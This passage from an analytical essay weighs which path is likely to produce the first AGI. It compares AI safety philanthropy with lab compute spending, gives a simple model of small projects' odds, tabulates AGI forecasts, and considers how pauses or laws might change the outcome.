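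For comparison, The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly five times what all those funders expected to give in the whole year. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate capability from safety, because Anthropic's spending includes the cost of running Claude for customers and some safety research, while the philanthropic total leaves out money for safety work from companies, governments and investors, including LawZero's new government funding and SSI's $7 billion.

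The balance could change quickly. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, put the combined charitable wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. TNW notes that paying out 10% a year would add about $37 billion in giving. Most of that could go to causes other than AI safety, but even a small part would transform the field. In its model, *AI safety philanthropic capital* sets a target of $6.84 billion a year for safety in the strict sense and estimates that the field couldn't spend that much well until 2033 because it would have too few people.

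How the laboratories divide their computing power is mostly unknown, and none of the estimates described here separates safety work from capability work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, based on the company's electricity capacity. Its estimates for OpenAI's rivals are less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the computing power that five leading developers use for research and for running finished models. Epoch AI has also compared the cost of final training runs with other research costs at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, using documents they published before going public.

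No leading laboratory seems to publish how it divides its computing power between capabilities and alignment research. The best-known figure, a fifth of OpenAI's computing power for its Superalignment team, was only a promise. The division would also be hard to define, since a single training run can teach a model both to write better code and to refuse dangerous requests.

### How much a small share matters

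A project with few resources can still win, especially if success depends more on a good idea than on scale. One simple way to describe this is to give a project with a share s of all resources a probability of coming first equal to

s^a / (s^a + (1 − s)^a),

where a measures how much scale matters and everyone else counts as one competitor. If alignment-first projects have 1% of the resources, their chance is 1% when a is 1. It rises to about 9% when a is 0.5 and falls to about 0.01% when a is 2. Knowing the share therefore lowers the odds of an alignment-first AGI without settling them, because nobody knows a.

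The best results of recent years suggest that AGI will need a lot of computing power. AlphaProof needed an enormous amount, and the companies with the most chips have generally produced the strongest models. But these results came from known methods, and an unknown method could need much less. If Byrnes is right that a new algorithm could reach superintelligence with 30 person-years of work or less, even ten people at LawZero could do that work in three years.

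This offers alignment-first projects less hope than it seems to, because other small groups would have the same advantage. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups and people around the world could train a superintelligence once the algorithm was known. Some researchers looking for alternatives to language models already describe their work with reassuring words such as "controllability" and "robustness", although he considers it the most dangerous kind of capability research. Even if small groups can win, careful ones are unlikely to unless they are much better at finding the algorithm.

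### What the forecasts assume

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | One system that passes four tests, including assembling a model car | Even odds by 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | An affordable system better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 |
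| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2116 |
| Byrnes | AGI, which he expects to be brain-like | Probably 5 to 25 years |

None of these forecasts assumes that AI will first automate AI research, though some of the forecasters probably expect it. Byrnes's forecast explicitly doesn't depend on it, since he expects rapid progress even without self-improvement. By contrast, the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, depend heavily on research automation. In the project's original scenario, AI 2027, a company first automates coding, then the rest of AI research, and reaches superintelligence within about a year. If experiments limit progress as severely as some economists think,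 the project's dates would slip much more than the others in the table.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is a good reason not to rely on any one date. Some researchers forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task) would arrive, and others forecast "full automation of labor" (every occupation). A machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the two forecasts are 69 years apart. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading conferences, but they answered before most of the mathematical and research results of 2025 and 2026.

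People who agree about the path can still disagree about the date. Erdil and Barnett both expect ordinary work to matter more than automated research. Yet in 2025, when they estimated how long AI would take to push economic growth above 5% a year, Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years and Erdil's was at least 30.

The date AGI arrives affects the probability of each path, because unfamiliar methods need time to catch up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the research path has an 80% chance of coming first if AGI arrives by 2032, but only 40% if it arrives later. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 should then give the research path a 60% chance overall, while someone who thinks there is a 10% chance should give it 44%. A person can therefore become less confident in the research path simply by expecting AGI later.

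No published survey or prediction market seems to cover which path will lead to the first AGI. The closest is probably a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which about three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But a system that uses a new approach could still come from automated research, a commercial product, or a safe design.

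### How the meaning of "arise from" changes the answer

If "arise from" refers to training, the research path seems the most likely source of an AGI built in the next few years, because the companies closest to AGI already train their models heavily on proofs, programs and other checkable problems. This could change if they shift most of their reinforcement learning to simulated office work, such as booking flights or balancing accounts. A program could still check the results, but few people would call an AGI trained this way a product of mathematics and technical research.

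If "automated research" means research done by AI systems, an early AGI is less likely to come from it. Anthropic estimated that people still led most of its work in late 2026. An AGI in 2027 might therefore come from research that people mostly directed, while one in 2035 would more probably come from research that AI systems did. On this reading, someone who expects AGI soon because current methods work well may have to conclude that it will not come from automated research.

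If the founders' purpose decides which path came first, a first AGI built by Anthropic could count for both sides. The company wants to make AI safe, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan. He adds that Anthropic says it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. An AGI from Anthropic would then come from a safety-minded company that had deliberately chosen the research path, rather than from an alignment-first project.

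### What a pause or a law could change

A pause changes which path reaches AGI first only if it delays the leaders by more than their lead. If a large company were five years from AGI and an alignment-first project fifteen, a pause limited to large companies would have to last more than ten years. The delays of 2026 lasted weeks or months, and companies are unlikely to accept much longer delays on their own. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the frontier by itself. A month later Anthropic did announce a delay of at least six weeks, but that is far short of ten years.

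A law could impose a longer pause on every large company, but it might help small groups build AGI first. Governments can find giant data centres and restrict what runs there. If Byrnes is right about brain-like AGI, the dangerous research needs only small experiments, and researchers publish much of it openly. He thinks governments have almost no chance of stopping that. His 2025 estimate of 5 to 25 years puts AGI between 2030 and 2050. If every year in that range were equally likely, a ban on large training runs from 2027 to 2037 would leave roughly a one-in-three chance that a small group built AGI before the ban ended.

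A law that required everyone to provide evidence of a safe design would favour alignment-first projects more directly, if governments could enforce it. But a strict law could reduce those projects' funding. Much of the expected growth in safety philanthropy depends on the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, and TNW argues that independent scrutiny of the leading companies increasingly depends on their valuations. A ten-year ban on training would probably make the companies' shares worth much less, just when alignment-first projects had the most time to use the money. Government grants like LawZero's would then matter far more.
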